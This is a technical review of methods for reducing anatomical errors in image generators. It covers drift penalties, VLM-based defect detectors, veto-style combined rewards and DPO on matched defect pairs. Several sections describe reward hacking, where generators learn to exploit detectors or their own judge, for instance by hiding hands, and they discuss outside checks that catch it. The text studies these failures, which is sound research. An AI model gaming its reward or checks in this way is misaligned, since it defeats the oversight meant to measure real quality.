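A stronger KL penalty, set by a larger β, can limit the errors that training adds. Suppose 20% of images are malformed and, because they are more vivid, all of them score 0.02 higher than the sound ones. With β = 0.02, the odds of a malformed image are multiplied by e, or about 2.7, and the error rate rises to 40%. With β = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by only 1.22, and the rate rises to 23%. However, the stronger penalty also makes the generator learn less from the reward where it is accurate.

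Zhang and Liu illustrated this trade-off by comparing the Flow-GRPO generator with a version trained without the penalty. Their average scores, 91% and 92% correct, were too close to favor either version. But without the penalty, every image had the same pale background, and different seeds gave nearly identical compositions. Success also fell by more than 10 percentage points on ten prompts, compared with one prompt for the version with the penalty.

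The drift penalty also preserved some of the original generator's mistakes. When trained with the penalty, the generator kept drawing "a purple bear" as a toy, which the detector counted as a teddy bear and marked wrong, but it learned to draw the animal when trained without the penalty. A strong drift penalty could similarly preserve errors in how a generator draws hands, even after a developer adds a reward that penalises them.

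Many recent systems omit the penalty. *E-GRPO*, by Zhang and colleagues, followed earlier work in leaving it out and relied on a second reward and a short run of 300 iterations. Stopping early also limits drift, but the developer has to know when to stop. Kim and colleagues used the reward to choose the earliest checkpoint at which the largest number of images outscored the original generator's. If the reward model misses malformed hands, this rule can't detect that they are becoming more common.

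## Adding a defect detector to the reward

When an ordinary reward doesn't penalize malformed hands, a developer can add a second score that measures only defects, while the original reward still covers appeal and prompt match. The new score has to rank well-formed images above malformed ones more reliably than existing scorers do, and keep doing so as training changes the images.

### How ArtifactReward works

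Hong and colleagues built their detector, ArtifactReward, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM. They left its weights unchanged and searched for a better prompt using about 200 labelled generated images, some with artifacts and some clean.

The search started from the question "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" Each round had four steps:

1. The VLM answered the current question for every labelled image. An answer counted as an error if the probability of "yes" was above 0.5 for a clean image or below 0.5 for a faulty one.
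2. A language model examined a sample of the errors and described what was wrong with the question.
3. It rewrote the question to fix the problem. Different samples of errors led to different rewrites.
4. The procedure scored the old and new questions on the labelled images and kept the best few for the next round.

In step 4, a question's score is the sum of log p(yes) over the faulty images and log p(no) over the clean ones. Suppose rewording the question raises p(yes) for a six-fingered portrait from 0.2 to 0.4. The VLM's written answer is still "no", but the portrait's contribution to the score rises from −1.61 to −0.92. The search can therefore find a question that better separates faulty images from clean ones by probability, even if few written answers change.

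The best question then supplies the reward:

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

In Hong and colleagues' example of a final question, the VLM has to look for irregular lighting, object placement, blending errors and other anomalies that affect realism. The question doesn't mention hands, limbs or the number of parts, so it covers a sixth finger only under "anomalies", if at all. An image with perfect anatomy and odd lighting could also get a low score. ArtifactReward therefore responds to structural errors as part of detecting problems with realism in general, and isn't specific to anatomy.

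### The four portraits again

In the earlier GRPO example, the vivid six-fingered portrait had the largest advantage. Suppose a detector gives the two six-fingered portraits 0.3 and the two sound ones 0.8. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.25, so the detector's advantages are −1 and 1. Adding them to the earlier ones gives:

| Image | Advantage from the first reward | Advantage from the detector | Sum |
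|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid, six fingers | 1.63 | −1 | 0.63 |
| Sound | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Sound | −0.82 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Dull, six fingers | −0.82 | −1 | −1.82 |

A sound image now ranks first, and the two sound images have a positive combined advantage. But the vivid six-fingered portrait is still above average, so the update makes it more likely. Its total advantage would become negative only if the developer multiplied the detector's advantage by more than 1.63.

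The order of the calculation also matters. If the developer added the raw scores before normalising, the four advantages would be about −0.94, 1.02, 0.98 and −1.06. The detector's scores would determine these values almost entirely, because they vary about 20 times as much as the first reward's.

### What ArtifactReward achieved

ArtifactReward ranked the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, tied in 2 and ranked it lower in 39, an accuracy of 0.80. ImageReward, the best of the existing scorers, had an accuracy of 0.68.

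Neither the paper nor the poster by Hong and colleagues states whether these pairs were separate from the images used to tune the question. The tuning set had about 200 samples and the test has 202 pairs, so they could come from the same collection. If they overlap, the accuracy of 0.80 is too high, but probably not by much, since the tuning changed only the wording of a question. If the search had tried 50 equally good questions on 200 pairs, the best one would score about 6 points above its true accuracy by luck alone. Subtracting 6 points would still leave ArtifactReward ahead of ImageReward.

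Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each of their training settings for Janus-Pro. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings on the WISE benchmark without and with the detector:

| Other rewards | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 1B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
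| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
| T2I-R1's four rewards | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

Realism rose in all ten comparisons. For the 7B model, HPS training alone had lowered realism below the original model's 0.547, and adding the detector raised it above that score. Ratings of how well the image matched the prompt also rose in nine of the ten.

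The aesthetic rating fell in every setting that included HPS, and rose slightly or stayed about the same in most of the others. Hong and colleagues attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour. This explanation fits the pattern because HPS is the reward that encourages exaggerated colour.

Some of the rise in realism could come from better colour and lighting. Less saturated images look more realistic whether or not the hands improve, and GPT-4o is a poor judge of hands. When Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) asked it directly in *ArtifactLens*, it flagged only 13.5% of images with anatomical errors. A second benchmark, scored by two fine-tuned language models, showed smaller gains in perceived quality for the 1B model, from 0.424 to 0.446 with HPS and from 0.448 to 0.449 with HPS and Grounding DINO.

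The example images show fewer warped and duplicated objects after training with the detector, and the faithfulness ratings in the previous section also rose. But Hong and colleagues report neither human ratings nor a count of malformed bodies before and after training. The results are good evidence that a detector makes images more realistic in general, but weaker evidence that it fixes anatomy.

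### ArtifactLens

Burgess and colleagues, at Stanford and Snap, published ArtifactLens in February 2026. Like ArtifactReward, it leaves the VLM's weights unchanged, but it gives the VLM much more help:

- **Specialists.** Separate prompts each look for one kind of error, such as an extra arm or a deformed face.
- **Crops.** Grounding DINO finds each person, and the VLM sees an enlarged crop along with the whole image.
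- **Examples.** Each prompt includes ten labelled images that resemble the one under test. The system picks them in similar-looking pairs, one sound and one faulty, so that the defect stands out as the difference.
- **Instruction search.** A language model writes many versions of the instruction, and the system keeps those that work best on labelled images.

The language model tended to write cautious instructions, which made the VLMs miss even more errors. Burgess and colleagues therefore prompted it to write instructions at random confidence levels, from very cautious to very ready to flag errors.

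ArtifactLens flags an image if any specialist flags any crop. This catches more errors but lets false alarms accumulate. With seven specialists, two people in the image and a 2% false-alarm rate on each check, the system would flag about 25% of defect-free images if the checks were independent.

The examples matter most. On MagicBench, GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.82 with the full system and 0.36 without the examples. Removing the instruction search left the score at 0.82, while replacing the specialists with a single prompt lowered it to 0.74.

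Burgess and colleagues tested the system on human anatomy using five benchmarks built by other teams. The table shows averages, and its last column is a rough calculation from precision, recall and the listed share of faulty images (65% to 71%).

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sound images cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked directly | 0.817 | 0.435 | 0.560 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in ArtifactLens | 0.755 | 0.906 | 0.817 | 39% |
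| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.807 | 0.135 | 0.217 | 93% |
| GPT-4o in ArtifactLens | 0.766 | 0.865 | 0.802 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked directly | 0.646 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B in ArtifactLens | 0.780 | 0.376 | 0.501 | 78% |
| MagicAssessor | 0.808 | 0.720 | 0.754 | 64% |

The best F1, 0.817, is only slightly above the roughly 0.81 that a detector would get by flagging every image, because so many of the benchmark images are faulty. Most of the gain over asking directly comes from flagging more images as faulty.

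Some of the improvement is real, though. In the signal-detection model from the section on VLM judges, the distance d between faulty and sound images rises from about 0.7 to 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from about 0.4 to 1.0 for GPT-4o. MagicAssessor, which was fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of labels, has about the same distance. These values are approximate because Burgess and colleagues filtered some of the benchmarks, and the true share of faulty images may differ.

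ArtifactLens reached these results with up to 5,000 labels per benchmark. With 400 labels, half of them used for validation, its average F1 was 0.744. A set of that size is small enough to collect again whenever a new generator makes new kinds of error.

ArtifactReward also uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which flagged fewer than 1% of the faulty images when asked directly. This helps explain why Hong and colleagues used the model's probabilities instead of its written answers. It also suggests that their result of 0.80 may not carry over to human bodies, which appear in none of the four published examples from their set.

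For other kinds of error, Burgess and colleagues used only the examples and the instruction search. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method had an F1 score of 0.68 on animal anatomy and 0.40 on object shape. MagicAssessor's precision and recall for these categories correspond to F1 scores of about 0.62 and 0.35. The method therefore transfers well to animals, but object shape remains hard for both detectors. It is unclear how much the method improves on asking the model directly, because the gains printed in the paper don't match the scores beside them.

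The experiments test ArtifactLens as a detector, not as a reward. Its false alarms would weaken the training signal but not remove it. If 20% of a generator's images are malformed, the average advantage of the well-formed images would be about 0.6 higher than that of the malformed ones, compared with 2.5 higher under a perfect detector. The number of VLM calls may be a larger obstacle. Scoring 170,000 images with seven specialists during a training run would take about 1.2 million calls, each with ten example images attached, even if every image showed only one person.

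### Arena's combined reward

Ban and colleagues published a larger system in October 2026. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter open generator, on several scores at once. One is the preference model trained on about 5 million Arena votes. The others come from rubrics, lists of yes/no questions that a VLM answers about each image:

- **Faithfulness.** About 18 questions per prompt check that the image contains what the user asked for.
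- **Constraints.** Further questions check for unwanted additions. They apply only when a language model has classified the prompt as strict, so a loose prompt such as "cat in red moccasins" still leaves room for invention.
- **Hack detectors.** These look for specific faults that the team saw after a first round of training.

Ban and colleagues chose the hack detectors by examining 205 failures of the first trained model. The recurring problems were garbled text that nobody had requested and a drift towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style. The first detector examines a single image, and the second compares the image with one from the untrained generator for the same prompt.

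The hack detectors don't add anything to the reward. They act as a one-sided veto on the preference score:

vetoed score = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalised preference score, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. A flagged image loses any above-average preference score, while an unflagged image gets no bonus.

A veto for malformed hands would cut the vivid six-fingered portrait from 1.63 to 0 and leave the other three at 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The six-fingered portraits and the sound ones would then have the same average, so this step would neither favour nor discourage six fingers. Adding a detector score to the reward pushes the generator harder towards sound hands, but a veto gives it less to exploit.

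Ban and colleagues compared both designs and several other choices by how often the trained generator beat the original, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge:

| Comparison | With Arena's preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on every prompt → only on strict prompts | 0.605 → 0.642 | 0.520 → 0.581 |
| Hack detectors on every prompt → only where relevant | 0.559 → 0.635 | 0.570 → 0.571 |
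| Detector score added to the reward → one-sided veto | 0.526 → 0.635 | 0.419 → 0.571 |
| Average of two checkpoints from one run → from two differently rewarded runs | 0.644 → 0.660 | 0.561 → 0.626 |

The preference model alone gave a win rate of 0.507, and faithfulness alone gave 0.366. Combining them gave 0.589, and adding the constraints raised it to 0.642.

The veto's advantage over the added score is large and also appears with GPT-5.4 as the judge and on 791 prompts from another benchmark. This suggests that adding ArtifactReward to the other rewards, as Hong and colleagues do, may work less well than using it as a veto. But the comparison included only one weight for the added score, so a smaller weight might have worked better. Each result also comes from a single run and from the best of five checkpoints.

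The hack detectors did not raise the win rate, which was 0.642 without them and 0.635 with them. But clean text accounted for 9% of the model's wins with the detectors, up from 3% without them. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without the detectors gave the highest win rate, 0.660.

People confirmed the improvement in blind votes on Arena's leaderboard. The final model's rating was 69 points above the original's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. However, voters judged the images as a whole, and Ban and colleagues did not count structural errors. Neither of their detectors checks for malformed bodies. The judge's instructions mention distortions only as one part of overall quality, so an image can win because of either a better hand or a better composition. The design could include an anatomy detector, but the results don't show how well one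 would work.

### Whether the generator learns to fool the detector

A defect detector is also a proxy, and training may exploit its errors as it exploits those of a preference model. The generator could learn to draw hands behind backs or in pockets. It could also shift to malformations that the detector misses, or to textures and lighting that lower p(yes) without changing the hand's shape.

Even simple selection makes a detector less useful over time. Suppose 20% of a generator's portraits have malformed hands, and the detector catches 80% of them. Training might then remove 90% of the malformed hands that the detector catches and none of the others. The true rate would fall by 72%, from 20% to 5.6%, but the detected rate would fall by 90%, from 16% to 1.6%. The detector would catch only 29% of the remaining faults, even though its weights and the question it was given had not changed.

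Hong and colleagues did not test directly whether Janus-Pro learned to exploit errors in ArtifactReward. The higher ratings from GPT-4o, a separate model, suggest that Janus-Pro did not only exploit such errors in those runs. But it may still have exploited errors on anatomy, which GPT-4o judges badly, or might do so in longer runs.

The most detailed evidence comes from generators that judge their own images. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, from October 2026, describes experiments with one of them, Scale-RAE. The reward was how likely the model was to answer "yes" when asked whether the image matched the prompt. The judge was either a frozen copy of the model or shared trainable weights with the generator, so that training changed both.

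| Measure | Frozen judge | Shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GenEval, a test of objects, counts and positions | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Judge's ability to rank a fixed set of good and bad images (0.5 is chance) | 0.81 throughout | 0.81 → 0.63 |

In all five runs with the frozen judge, the model's own score rose while the average of HPS v2, PickScore and ImageReward fell. The images still looked coherent, but they no longer matched their prompts. For example, a cat that should have looked out of the window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van. As training continued, the frozen judge's rank correlation with the outside scorers on new images fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

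ArtifactReward has separate weights from Janus-Pro, so training the generator can't corrupt it the way it corrupted the shared judge. But it can still become outdated like the frozen judge, which became inaccurate on new images even though it was still accurate on the old ones. So a detector's accuracy on a fixed test set, such as the 202 pairs, can't show whether it still works after the generator has been trained.

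The study concerns prompt match, not anatomy, so the size of the effect may not be the same for anatomy. Exploitation also didn't occur with every reward. When the reward was the model's confidence in removing noise from its own images, the GenEval score fell by no more than 0.3 points, though the images became less varied.

### Retraining, weighting and human checks

One response is to update the detector as the generator changes. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with PickScore in *The Image as Its Own Reward*. They tracked the average scores of the generated images and of a set of reference images. They took a higher average for the generated images as a sign of reward hacking, and whenever they saw it, they retrained part of PickScore to prefer the references.

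Another version of the method used a small classifier on top of the DINOv2 image encoder, trained to tell reference images from generated ones. In 72.4% of comparisons, human raters preferred the resulting generator's images to the original Stable Diffusion 3's on aesthetics.

This method is less suited to correcting anatomy because its reference images may contain anatomical errors themselves. Mao and colleagues generated the references with Qwen-Image, and MagicAssessor flagged anatomical errors in 56% of that generator's images of people. A reward model that learns to prefer such references may learn Qwen-Image's malformed hands as well as its colours and textures. Updating the detector can also make training less stable, because the reward keeps changing. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes this problem in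 music generators, and its method starts with only one detector update for every five generator updates.

A detector built from a question and a few hundred labels is easier to update, provided the new labels come from a source other than the detector itself. In the self-judging study, the researchers refreshed the frozen judge five times on new images it had labelled itself. Each refresh helped only briefly, and the peak correlation with the outside scorers fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds.

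Limiting the detector's weight reduces the reward for fooling it, but also the reward for drawing correct hands. With half the weight, the vivid six-fingered portrait in the example would again have the highest total, 1.13 against 0.50 for the better of the anatomically correct portraits. Normalising the detector's scores within each group can also undo a limit on their raw values. If the detector gave the four portraits 0.80, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.80, their advantages would still be −1, 1, 1 and −1. Late in training, when most images pass, the generator would learn mainly from small and possibly meaningless differences, a problem that a veto with a fixed threshold avoids.

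In the self-judging study, drift penalties weak enough to let the generator keep learning still left a clear drop in the outside scores, and stronger penalties mostly stopped it from learning. Scoring one image in sixteen with the outside models worked better. GenEval accuracy was 0.495 before training, 0.449 after training on the self-judge alone, and 0.544 after training with the outside scores added. A fuller version, which used the outside models on the most suspicious images, reached 0.602.

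Those outside scores came from HPS v2, PickScore and ImageReward, which would be poor checks on hands. For anatomy, people would have to provide the scores. Ban and colleagues' training setup generates 172,800 images over 150 rounds, so checking one in sixteen would take 10,800 labels, or 30 hours at ten seconds each. People also miss errors. Burgess and colleagues had ten people look for malformed hands in 600 images, and their majority vote found only 62% of those that the benchmarks had labelled.

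A smaller check at the end of training is still worthwhile. Raters could look at 200 images from before training and 200 from after, mixed together so they don't know which is which. A drop in the defect rate from 20% to 10% would be nearly three standard errors. Raters should also count the visible hands, in case the generator has learned to hide them.

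## Training on image pairs that differ only in the defect

Another fix is to change the preference data instead of adding a detector to the reward. Each training pair shows nearly the same picture twice, once with a normal body and once with a malformed one, so the two images are ranked on anatomy alone. No detector runs during training, so the generator can't learn to exploit one.

The fullest test of this idea is ASAP (Alignment via Synthetic Anatomical Preferences), which Li and colleagues published together with HAF-Bench.

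### How ASAP makes its pairs

Each pair takes four steps:

1. A program extracts the pose from an image of a person as a skeleton of joints, and a VLM expands the prompt into a detailed caption.
2. A version of FLUX that accepts skeletons draws a new person from the caption and the pose. Annotators discard images with implausible anatomy.
3. The procedure damages the body in one of two ways. Either an inpainting model redraws one part under an instruction to make an anatomical error, or a program alters the skeleton's joints or connections and FLUX draws the picture again with the same caption.
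4. Annotators check the pair. They keep it only if the first image is sound and of good quality, the second has a clear anatomical error, and the rest of the picture matches.

Eleven annotators screened about 25,000 candidates this way and kept 10,652 pairs. Each pair comes with a mask that marks the damaged region.

Li and colleagues used SSIM, a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images, to measure how closely the paired images match. SSIM averaged 0.53 inside the damaged regions and 0.98 outside them. For the waving woman, both images in such a pair would show the same face, light and colours, but one would also show a sixth finger.

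The two images may still differ in a less visible way. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that inpainting one region leaves traces across the whole image, and that detectors of AI-generated images rely on them. If ASAP's inpainted images also have these traces, training could partly teach the generator to avoid them instead of malformed hands. Pairs made by altering the skeleton should be less affected, because the same generator generates both images in full.

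### The DPO loss

ASAP trains the generator with a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the formula for a generator tuned with a drift penalty, in which each image's probability is proportional to p_original × exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives

r = β × log(p_tuned / p_original) + a constant that is the same for every image of one prompt

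The constant cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model, so the generator's own probabilities predict which image wins:

P(w preferred to l) = sigmoid(β × [log(p_tuned(w) / p_original(w)) − log(p_tuned(l) / p_original(l))])

Here w is the winning image and l the losing one. Diffusion and flow-matching models can't easily calculate these probabilities, so the version of DPO for image generators uses training error instead. Let E be the model's squared error when it tries to predict the noise or velocity for a noisy copy of an image. A lower error stands for a higher probability. The preference gap and the loss are then

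δ = [E_original(w) − E_tuned(w)] − [E_original(l) − E_tuned(l)]

loss = −log sigmoid(β × δ)

The gap is the improvement on the well-formed image minus the improvement on the malformed one. Suppose the error on the five-fingered portrait falls from 0.50 to 0.49 and the error on the six-fingered one stays at 0.50. The gap is then 0.01. With β = 100, the default that Li and colleagues used for FLUX, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

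The loss depends only on the gap, so it can also fall while the generator gets worse. If the error rose to 0.52 on the sound portrait and to 0.53 on the malformed one, the gap would again be 0.01 and the loss 0.31. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on ordinary preference pairs. The gap widened, but the errors on both winning and losing images tended to rise, and image quality could deteriorate. Their method weakens the push away from the losing image whenever that push would raise the error on the winning one.

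### ASAP's two changes

ASAP first gives the damaged region extra weight. The squared error at each point is multiplied by

1 + αM

where M is 1 inside the damaged region and 0 elsewhere. Li and colleagues set α to 10. Suppose a hand covers 2% of the picture and the errors are even across it. With equal weights, the hand contributes 2% of the total error. With the extra weight it contributes 0.02 × 11 = 0.22, against 0.98 for everything else, or about 18%.

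However, the 2% understates the hand's influence on the preference gap. *Di3PO* (Reddy, Malhi et al., 2026) points out that standard DPO adds the same noise to both images of a pair. Where the images match, their errors nearly match too, and largely cancel in δ. If they cancelled completely, the whole gap would come from the hand even without extra weight, and a weight of 11 would only multiply the gap by 11, much as a larger β would. The cancellation is incomplete in real pairs, because the rest of the picture isn't quite identical and the network combines information from different regions.

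The other change gives the gap a finite target, τ:

loss = (δ − τ)²

Here δ is the gap calculated with the extra weight. Ordinary DPO always rewards a wider gap, but its push weakens as the gap grows. With β = 100, the push at a gap of 0.01 is a little over half as strong as at zero, and at 0.03 it is about a tenth as strong as at zero. ASAP's loss stops widening the gap when it reaches τ and narrows it if it exceeds τ. For FLUX, Li and colleagues set τ to 0.01. Values of 0.001 or less left more anatomical errors, while values of 0.1 or more lowered HPSv3 scores with little further improvement in anatomy.

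### Which pairs reduce anatomical errors

To test the pairs separately from these changes, Li and colleagues trained generators with plain DPO on four kinds of pair. They used the same prompts, number of pairs and training settings each time. The table shows the anatomical error rate on HAF-Bench, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro.

| Training pairs | FLUX.1-dev | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.417 | 0.873 |
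| Two separate images, ranked by reward | 0.415 | 0.823 |
| Best against worst of a larger group, by reward | 0.371 | 0.804 |
| Real photograph against a damaged version | 0.356 | 0.783 |
| Checked generated image against a damaged version | 0.293 | 0.775 |

Li and colleagues averaged their results over five seeds. If that means 2,500 images per generator, each rate has a standard error of about one percentage point or less. For FLUX, ordinary ranked pairs therefore had no detectable effect, and localised pairs had a large one.

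A reward score chose the winner in both the ordinary and the best-against-worst pairs, so the comparison tests the effect of labeling pairs with a reward model and doesn't directly test human votes. Li and colleagues don't name the reward, but among the versions they scored, the generators trained on best-against-worst pairs had the highest PickScore, which suggests that PickScore supplied the labels.

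A weak signal about anatomy could explain why best-against-worst pairs did better than ordinary ones. Suppose a reward scores well-formed images 0.3 standard deviations higher than malformed ones on average. In random pairs with one image of each kind, the well-formed image scores higher about 58% of the time. This rises to about 70% when the pairs are the best and worst of eight images, because a large difference in score is more likely to reflect every feature that the reward responds to. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) found a similar advantage for general preferences. DPO learned faster and reached a better final result with the pairs furthest apart in reward than with the closest pairs.

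Ordinary pairs did help SDXL, and localised pairs beat them by only 4.8 percentage points, compared with 12.2 on FLUX. SDXL's errors may be obvious enough that an ordinary reward penalises them. SDXL may also have gained from imitating a better generator, since FLUX generated ASAP's sound images. Fine-tuning SDXL on those images without their malformed counterparts lowered its error rate from 0.873 to 0.820. The same training lowered FLUX's rate only from 0.417 to 0.391, so most of FLUX's improvement came from the contrast within each pair.

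*Di3PO* supports the case for matched pairs with a test on text. Reddy and colleagues asked Imagen 3 for pictures with two panels that shared a background, one with a correctly spelled word and one with a misspelling. They split each picture in half, checked the pairs with a VLM and used 300 of them to train SDXL. On 2,000 new prompts, the average word error rate was:

| Training of SDXL | Word error rate |
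|---|---|
| None | 0.72 |
| Correct images only | 0.72 |
| DPO on pairs with different backgrounds | 0.74 |
| DPO on pairs with matching backgrounds | 0.65 |

The method helped only when the backgrounds matched. A misspelled word can consist of perfectly formed letters, so this isn't a test of structural errors, but the training problem is the same because a small region determines which image should win.

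### Real photographs as the sound images

On FLUX, Li and colleagues found that photographs worked less well than checked generated images as the sound image in each pair (0.356 against 0.293), even though photographs have no generation errors. On SDXL the difference (0.783 against 0.775) was within sampling error.

Li and colleagues suggest that generated images work better than photographs because they are closer to what the generator already produces. This fits SDXL's smaller gain from using them instead of photographs, since a version of FLUX generated the images and they were close to FLUX's output but not to SDXL's.

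Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*. They took professional photographs, used a program to find the most eye-catching region, and had an older inpainting model redraw it badly. With 512 such pairs, DPO alone raised the average HPSv3 score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 5.98 to 6.11. They then added a training stage before DPO that moved the generator's output closer to photographs in general. That stage alone raised the score to 6.83, and both stages together to 7.33.

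These gains did not depend on local damage. When Chen and colleagues replaced each damaged photograph with an entirely new image generated from the photograph's caption, the HPSv3 score still reached 7.09 and PickScore was practically unchanged. This doesn't contradict the results for anatomy and spelling. Chen and colleagues did not measure anatomy, and a model can learn general quality from a pair that differs everywhere because general quality depends on the whole picture.

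### Better anatomy with a lower HPSv3 score

Plain DPO on localised pairs made FLUX draw better bodies but lowered its average HPSv3 score. Li and colleagues tested ASAP's two changes separately to see which of them prevented this:

| Training of FLUX.1-dev | Anatomical error rate | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 10.31 |
| Plain DPO on localised pairs | 0.293 | 9.68 |
| With extra weight on the damaged region | 0.283 | 9.72 |
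| With a finite target | 0.337 | 10.36 |
| With both (full ASAP) | 0.289 | 10.36 |

The finite target restored the HPSv3 score but left more errors, and the extra weight then removed most of those. The weight alone made little difference, as expected if matching backgrounds already cancel in the preference gap. It may matter more with a finite target because training stops widening the gap once it reaches τ. Without the weight, small differences elsewhere in the picture can account for more of that gap, so less of it has to come from the hand.

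Li and colleagues also tried to fix plain DPO by changing β and by stopping training early. A larger β or fewer steps kept HPSv3 scores higher but repaired fewer bodies, and no combination they tried balanced the two as well as full ASAP.

The last row of the table is strong evidence that the drop from 10.31 to 9.68 doesn't come from HPSv3 scoring malformed bodies higher. Full ASAP had almost the same error rate as plain DPO, but its HPSv3 score was 0.68 higher, so better anatomy can't have been what lowered the score. The lower score was probably correct, since Li and colleagues describe the plain DPO images as visibly worse overall, and Fu and colleagues show how DPO can cause such damage. The drop also did not occur on SDXL, where plain DPO raised the HPSv3 score slightly, from 6.37 to 6.53, though full ASAP raised it much further, to 7.45.

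The comparison between the original FLUX and full ASAP is a better test of sensitivity to anatomy. The error rate fell by 12.8 percentage points, while HPSv3 rose by only 0.053 and PickScore by 0.017. If nothing else in the images had changed, repairing a body would have raised an image's PickScore by about 0.13 on average. With that gap, PickScore predicts that only 53% of people would choose the repaired image.

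But fine-tuning changed more than the error rate. Fine-tuning on the sound images alone raised ImageReward from 1.037 to 1.097, almost as much as full ASAP did (1.102), while removing far fewer errors. Small losses in style could also have offset a gain in PickScore from better anatomy. A generator's error rate can fall substantially while its average preference scores barely move, but we can't tell from these averages how strongly each scorer penalises a malformed hand.

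ASAP's own pairs could show this much more directly. Researchers could score both images in each pair with HPSv3 and PickScore and count how often the sound image scores higher. Li and colleagues don't report such a test. It would work best on the pairs with altered skeletons, where traces of inpainting can't reveal which image has the defect.

### Earlier work with marked regions

Liang, He and colleagues marked where images were wrong before ASAP did. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), they had annotators click on the implausible parts of about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic and rate each image for plausibility, prompt match, aesthetics and overall quality. They then trained a model to predict the ratings and produce a heatmap of the faulty areas.

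On about 1,000 test images, PickScore's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with human ratings of prompt match but only 0.01 with human ratings of plausibility, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test probably understates PickScore's sensitivity, because the images came from different prompts and PickScore learned only to compare images for the same prompt. But this can't fully explain the low correlation with plausibility, since the prompt match test had the same disadvantage.

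Liang and colleagues produced eight images for each of 12,564 prompts and fine-tuned the generator Muse on the most plausible ones. Annotators judged the fine-tuned model's images more plausible than the original's in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%. The team used only the plausibility score for this, but suggested using the heatmaps as training weights in future work, which is close to what ASAP does with its masks.

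Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, used these heatmaps to restrict what training may change. Their method passes the gradient of the plausibility score back into the generator, as DRaFT does, but adds a penalty:

objective = reward − β × (change outside the faulty region)

For each prompt, the original and the tuned generator start from the same noise, so their images can be compared. If the heatmap marks only a waving woman's hand, the tuned generator incurs a penalty for changing her face or the background.

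Eleven annotators per prompt compared the results with the original images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, on 100 prompts where that generator had made obvious errors:

| Method | Fewer artifacts | More artifacts | Worse prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| Focus-N-Fix | 56% | 7% | 7% |

The penalty hardly increased the share of images that improved, but it greatly reduced the share that got worse. ASAP's changes to DPO had a similar effect on FLUX, where they mainly protected overall quality and left the error rate almost unchanged. In ASAP, however, the protection came from the finite target; weighting the damaged region alone barely raised HPSv3.

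Xing and colleagues still depend on a learned plausibility score, so a generator could exploit the score's mistakes inside the marked region. ASAP avoids this risk because people have checked every pair, but at ten seconds per pair, one person would need about 70 hours to screen 25,000 pairs.

### What ASAP leaves unrepaired

After ASAP training, Gemini 3 Pro still found anatomical errors in 28.9% of FLUX's images on HAF-Bench and 76.4% of SDXL's. Human raters confirmed the improvement, judging 26.8% of the tuned FLUX's images faulty, down from 45.2% before training, and 85.7% of the tuned SDXL's, down from 97.5%.

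Li and colleagues found that when the original generator badly malforms a large part of a body, the tuned one often repairs it only partly. It may separate fused fingers without producing a correct hand. The error rate doesn't reflect such partial repairs. ASAP also doesn't fix prompt mismatches, so the tuned generator may draw a plausible hand that makes the wrong gesture.

Artificial damage may also differ from the errors that generators make by themselves. An inpainting model prompted to draw a bad hand may produce some kinds of bad hand more often than others. The annotators also kept only clear errors, so subtle ones are probably rare in the data. Li and colleagues show pairs of natural and artificial errors that look alike, but they chose these examples and don't claim to cover every kind of error.

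ASAP's improvement carries over to new prompts, though less strongly. Li and colleagues tested it on 1,250 prompts about dance, acrobatics, film and similar subjects that they had not used to build their dataset or benchmark, which makes this better evidence of transfer than the HAF-Bench result. FLUX's error rate fell from 22.3% to 17.6%, a reduction of about a fifth, compared with almost a third on HAF-Bench.

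The dataset covers only human bodies, so the results don't show whether such training would straighten a warped racket or remove a dog's fifth leg. The inpainting step could in principle damage objects and animals too, but altering a skeleton requires a generator that takes one as input, and objects like rackets have no joints to move. Both generators in the study, SDXL (2023) and FLUX.1-dev (2024), are also older. A newer generator makes fewer gross errors, so pairs built around obvious damage might teach it less.
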